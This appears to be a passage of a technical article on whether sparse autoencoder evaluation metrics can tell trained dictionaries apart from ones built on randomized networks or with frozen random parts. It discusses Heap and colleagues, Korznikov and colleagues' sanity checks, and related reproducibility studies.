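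- In another, they did the same but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and the matching weights at its output.
- They also used the model's original weights from before any training.
- As a negative control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the model had no consistent way to tell tokens apart.

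They trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents per activation dimension and an L0 of 32. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. The model then received passages with some tokens marked and judged from each description whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The researchers scored these judgments by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

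In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the negative control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomized models' activations about as well as the trained model's in many settings, and often far better than the negative control's. The pattern held on Pythia 160M when the researchers changed the SAE's width and L0, and in a smaller set of experiments with ten times as much training data.

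In the smallest models, the randomized versions did score lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to describe. The dictionary sizes fit this explanation. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. At 64 latents per dimension, the smallest model's SAEs have 32,768 latents, fewer than one per token, and the largest model's have 262,144, about five per token.

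These results agree more closely with the earlier ones than Heap and colleagues imply. They say Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models, but in that study the median score for predicting activations was higher for the random model. Both studies found that random networks can get high automated scores and that their latents are simpler than those of trained networks.

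In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that the three latents shown from the random models were all single-token. Another reply blamed the evaluation method and predicted that latents from random networks would look much worse on close inspection. The manual reading of the one-layer model supports that prediction, but nobody has published a similar blind reading for the larger models.

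### How tokens survive random weights

A random transformer is still a fixed function, so it gives "file" the same starting vector each time the token appears. The shortcut connections between layers carry that vector forward. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, but the activation vectors for "file" still resemble one another, so an SAE can learn a latent for them. The negative control removes this consistency, and its score falls to chance.

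The input may also contain finer structure that random weights preserve. Suppose an input vector is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

where z is a sparse list of features, the columns of D are their directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

Multiplying by a random matrix changes the features' directions but not the sparse list z. For example, if the embeddings of French words share a direction, their activations after the multiplication will share one too.

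A transformer also contains nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments. They stored three sparse features in two dimensions, where the points formed one arm per feature, and passed the points through a small random network with ReLUs. The arms remained, with fewer points between them. In another experiment, they compared structured inputs with Gaussian noise. Before the random network, an SAE could reconstruct the structured inputs with much sparser codes than the noise. After it, an SAE could reconstruct both with almost equally sparse codes. Random networks may therefore both preserve sparse structure and create it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

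The version with trained embeddings contains some learned structure, since training tends to give related words similar vectors. But the version with random embeddings scored about as well, so a good score doesn't require that structure.

### Measuring how abstract a latent is

To capture the difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If token t accounts for a share p_t of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples, the entropy is

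$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on 16 different tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the negative control also had consistently high entropy, and its latents fired on many tokens with no pattern that a description could capture. Low entropy doesn't rule out a learned feature. A latent for "the in physics" fires on one word and has an entropy of 0, like a latent for every "the", but the network has to use the context to distinguish "the" in physics text from "the" elsewhere.

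A stricter measure can make the random-network control informative. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the raw dimensions of language models, without an SAE. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and versions with random weights scored between 0.60 and 0.68. Of 175 features, 11 reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Mistral model, and none did in the random Qwen and Gemma models. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random weights.

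*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons explicit. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard analyses, found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing every finding against a meaningful alternative hypothesis. For an SAE latent, one obvious alternative is that it only detects a particular token.

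### Known features that the SAE misses

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the number of features and the sparsity of the data.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them, and missing information can't explain why the other three designs failed.

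In the second test, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

This gap between reconstruction and recovery arises partly because some features occur much more often than others. With the frequencies used here, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–60% of all feature occurrences. An SAE that learned only those could explain much of the variance while missing most of the features, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare one. The test with equal frequencies is stronger evidence against using reconstruction as a guide, because the three failing SAEs could not rely on a small set of common features to explain the variance.

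Korznikov and colleagues argue that, since their features were independent, more realistic data would only be harder. This isn't certain, because their data have 0.2 active features per dimension, more than twice the density implied by an L0 of 200 for Gemma 2 2B, and real features may be easier to separate for other reasons. In their tests on the more structured data of SynthSAEBench, TopK again recovered features best, while Matryoshka did worst. Matryoshka had come first in the benchmark's own comparison, so the ranking seems to depend on how researchers train and configure each design.

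### Three partly random SAEs

Without known features in a real model, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores when it can't learn some of its parts. They trained three baselines on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random decoder directions throughout training, but the encoder can learn.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random encoder directions, but the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.
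- The *soft-frozen decoder* can turn each decoder direction, as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. Its encoder can learn freely.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, from layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent classifies texts (random guessing scores 0.5). Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

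| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Gemma, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Gemma, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Gemma, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Llama, fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Llama, soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Llama, frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
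| Llama, frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The paper's abstract says the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did that well on both. The two fully frozen baselines were far behind the trained SAEs on reconstruction in both models and on editing in Gemma.

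The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5. On Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05. On Llama, even the trained SAE barely exceeded 0.5, so similar scores there are little evidence of whether the dictionaries are similar. The same is true of Gemma's layer 19, where all the scores were between 0.49 and 0.52.

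Korznikov and colleagues repeated the runs with three seeds and tested whether the trained SAEs did better. Their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no difference. "Surprisingly close on some measures" would describe these results better than "matched".

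The soft-frozen baseline's latents could also be described almost as accurately as the trained SAE's. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which of 100 passages activated that latent. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK SAE on Gemma and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

### Why random directions can score well

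The description and probing tests use only a latent's activations, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so a latent can fire on a meaningful set of inputs even though its decoder direction is random. These two tests can't detect that the direction is wrong.

A frozen encoder is a harder case, but its input still comes from a trained network, which gives related texts similar activation vectors. Texts whose activations have an unusually high value along a random direction will therefore often have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues add that, with tens of thousands of latents, at least one is likely to correlate with any given concept by chance.

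*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) found a similar split in a transformer trained on disease histories. Random directions beat its SAE on some measures of how strongly latents were associated with particular contexts. But the random directions left 67% of the variance in the activations unexplained, while the SAE left 0.2%.

### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds as though a direction has hardly moved. But a unit vector d with that similarity to its random start r can be written as

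$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r, and the squares add up to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Training can choose u freely, so the direction can contain a learned component of length 0.6.

That is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's activation vectors, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. These SAEs have 73,728 latents, and even the closest of that many random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. Turning that latent as far as the rule allows would raise the similarity to about 0.67.

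Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the soft-frozen SAE succeeds by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation shows that a latent almost certainly can't point exactly at the feature, but the latent could still contain part of it.

Several latents can also share a feature. One latent of the form above can reconstruct 36% of the squared length of a feature along u. If k latents have the same learned component and unrelated random ones, the random parts partly cancel, and together they can reconstruct

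$$\frac{0.36\,k}{0.36\,k+0.64}.$$

This is 53% for two latents and 69% for four. Nobody has checked whether the soft-frozen SAEs do this, but mostly random directions could carry a good deal of learned structure this way.

The researchers' own results suggest that the learned component matters. They tried stricter limits on Gemma, and the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start gives the case with no learned component at all:

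| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

(The frozen decoder's explained variance is lower here than in the previous table because that one used random directions matched to the spread of the real activations.)

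Allowing a learned component of just 0.31 closes most of the gap in explained variance and about three quarters of the gap in editing. Those gains can't come from the random starting directions, because the frozen decoder has them too. Probing results hardly change with the limit, as expected, since probing doesn't use the decoder.

### A weak metric or an empty dictionary

The results are much stronger evidence about the metrics than about SAEs. If a dictionary with random parts scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is poor evidence that the trained dictionary found the network's features, though it may still have found them.

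The abstract of an earlier version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* said that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version says instead that current metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and calls the findings a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. No other researchers seem to have published a direct reply to *Sanity Checks*.

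Agreement between seeds is evidence that ordinary SAEs do learn directions. Suppose two SAEs start from unrelated random directions, and a latent in each learns the same component u. If both latents stay at the soft-frozen limit, their cosine similarity is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To reach 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, each latent needs a learned component of at least 0.84, so its cosine similarity to its starting direction can be at most 0.55.

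Many latents do reach that threshold. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower figure for Llama 3 8B, 30%, but even those matched latents must have moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit. The matched latents could still share a bias of the method, and the unmatched ones may have learned less or learned something different.

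Korznikov and colleagues found that one JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. After 10% of training, the directions' similarities to their starting points were concentrated near 0.8. The researchers suggest that SAEs may succeed mainly by making small adjustments to random directions, which they call *lazy training*.

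The directions an SAE learns early in training can still change, though. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied SAEs on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the decoder directions of different runs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. By the end, they were about 2.4 times as similar to each other as those of random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that after limited training, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between runs is within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. An SAE whose training stops when reconstruction levels off may therefore be much closer to random than one trained for longer.

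### How these controls differ from the saliency tests

Heap and colleagues present their control as a version of the sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps. The controls share the idea of comparing a result with one from which learning has been removed, but they remove different things and compare different outputs:

| Control | What becomes random | What researchers compare | What a clear difference shows |
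|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency weight test | The network's weights | Two maps of the same image | The map depends on those weights |
| SAE on a random network | The network's weights | The scores of two dictionaries | The score responds to what the network learned |
| Frozen SAE | Part of the dictionary | The scores of two dictionaries | Learning that part improves the score |

When guided backpropagation fails the weight test, the maps from the trained and randomized networks look almost the same, so the map provides no information about the later layers. When an SAE control fails, the scores are alike, but the latents may still be very different, as the entropy results indicate. The closest SAE equivalent to the outline in a guided map is a latent for "file", which can appear whether or not the network has learned anything.

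Different kinds of bad results also score well on the two sets of tests. A noisy map does well in a saliency test because it changes whenever the weights do. Noise does badly in the automated description tests, but a trivial latent does well because it is easy to describe.

A dictionary that clearly beats every frozen baseline has learned something useful about the activations, but its latents can still divide the network's features wrongly. For example, the "starts with S" latent in Gemma 2 2B classifies words far better than a random direction would but misses "short", a failure that comparison with a random dictionary would not reveal.
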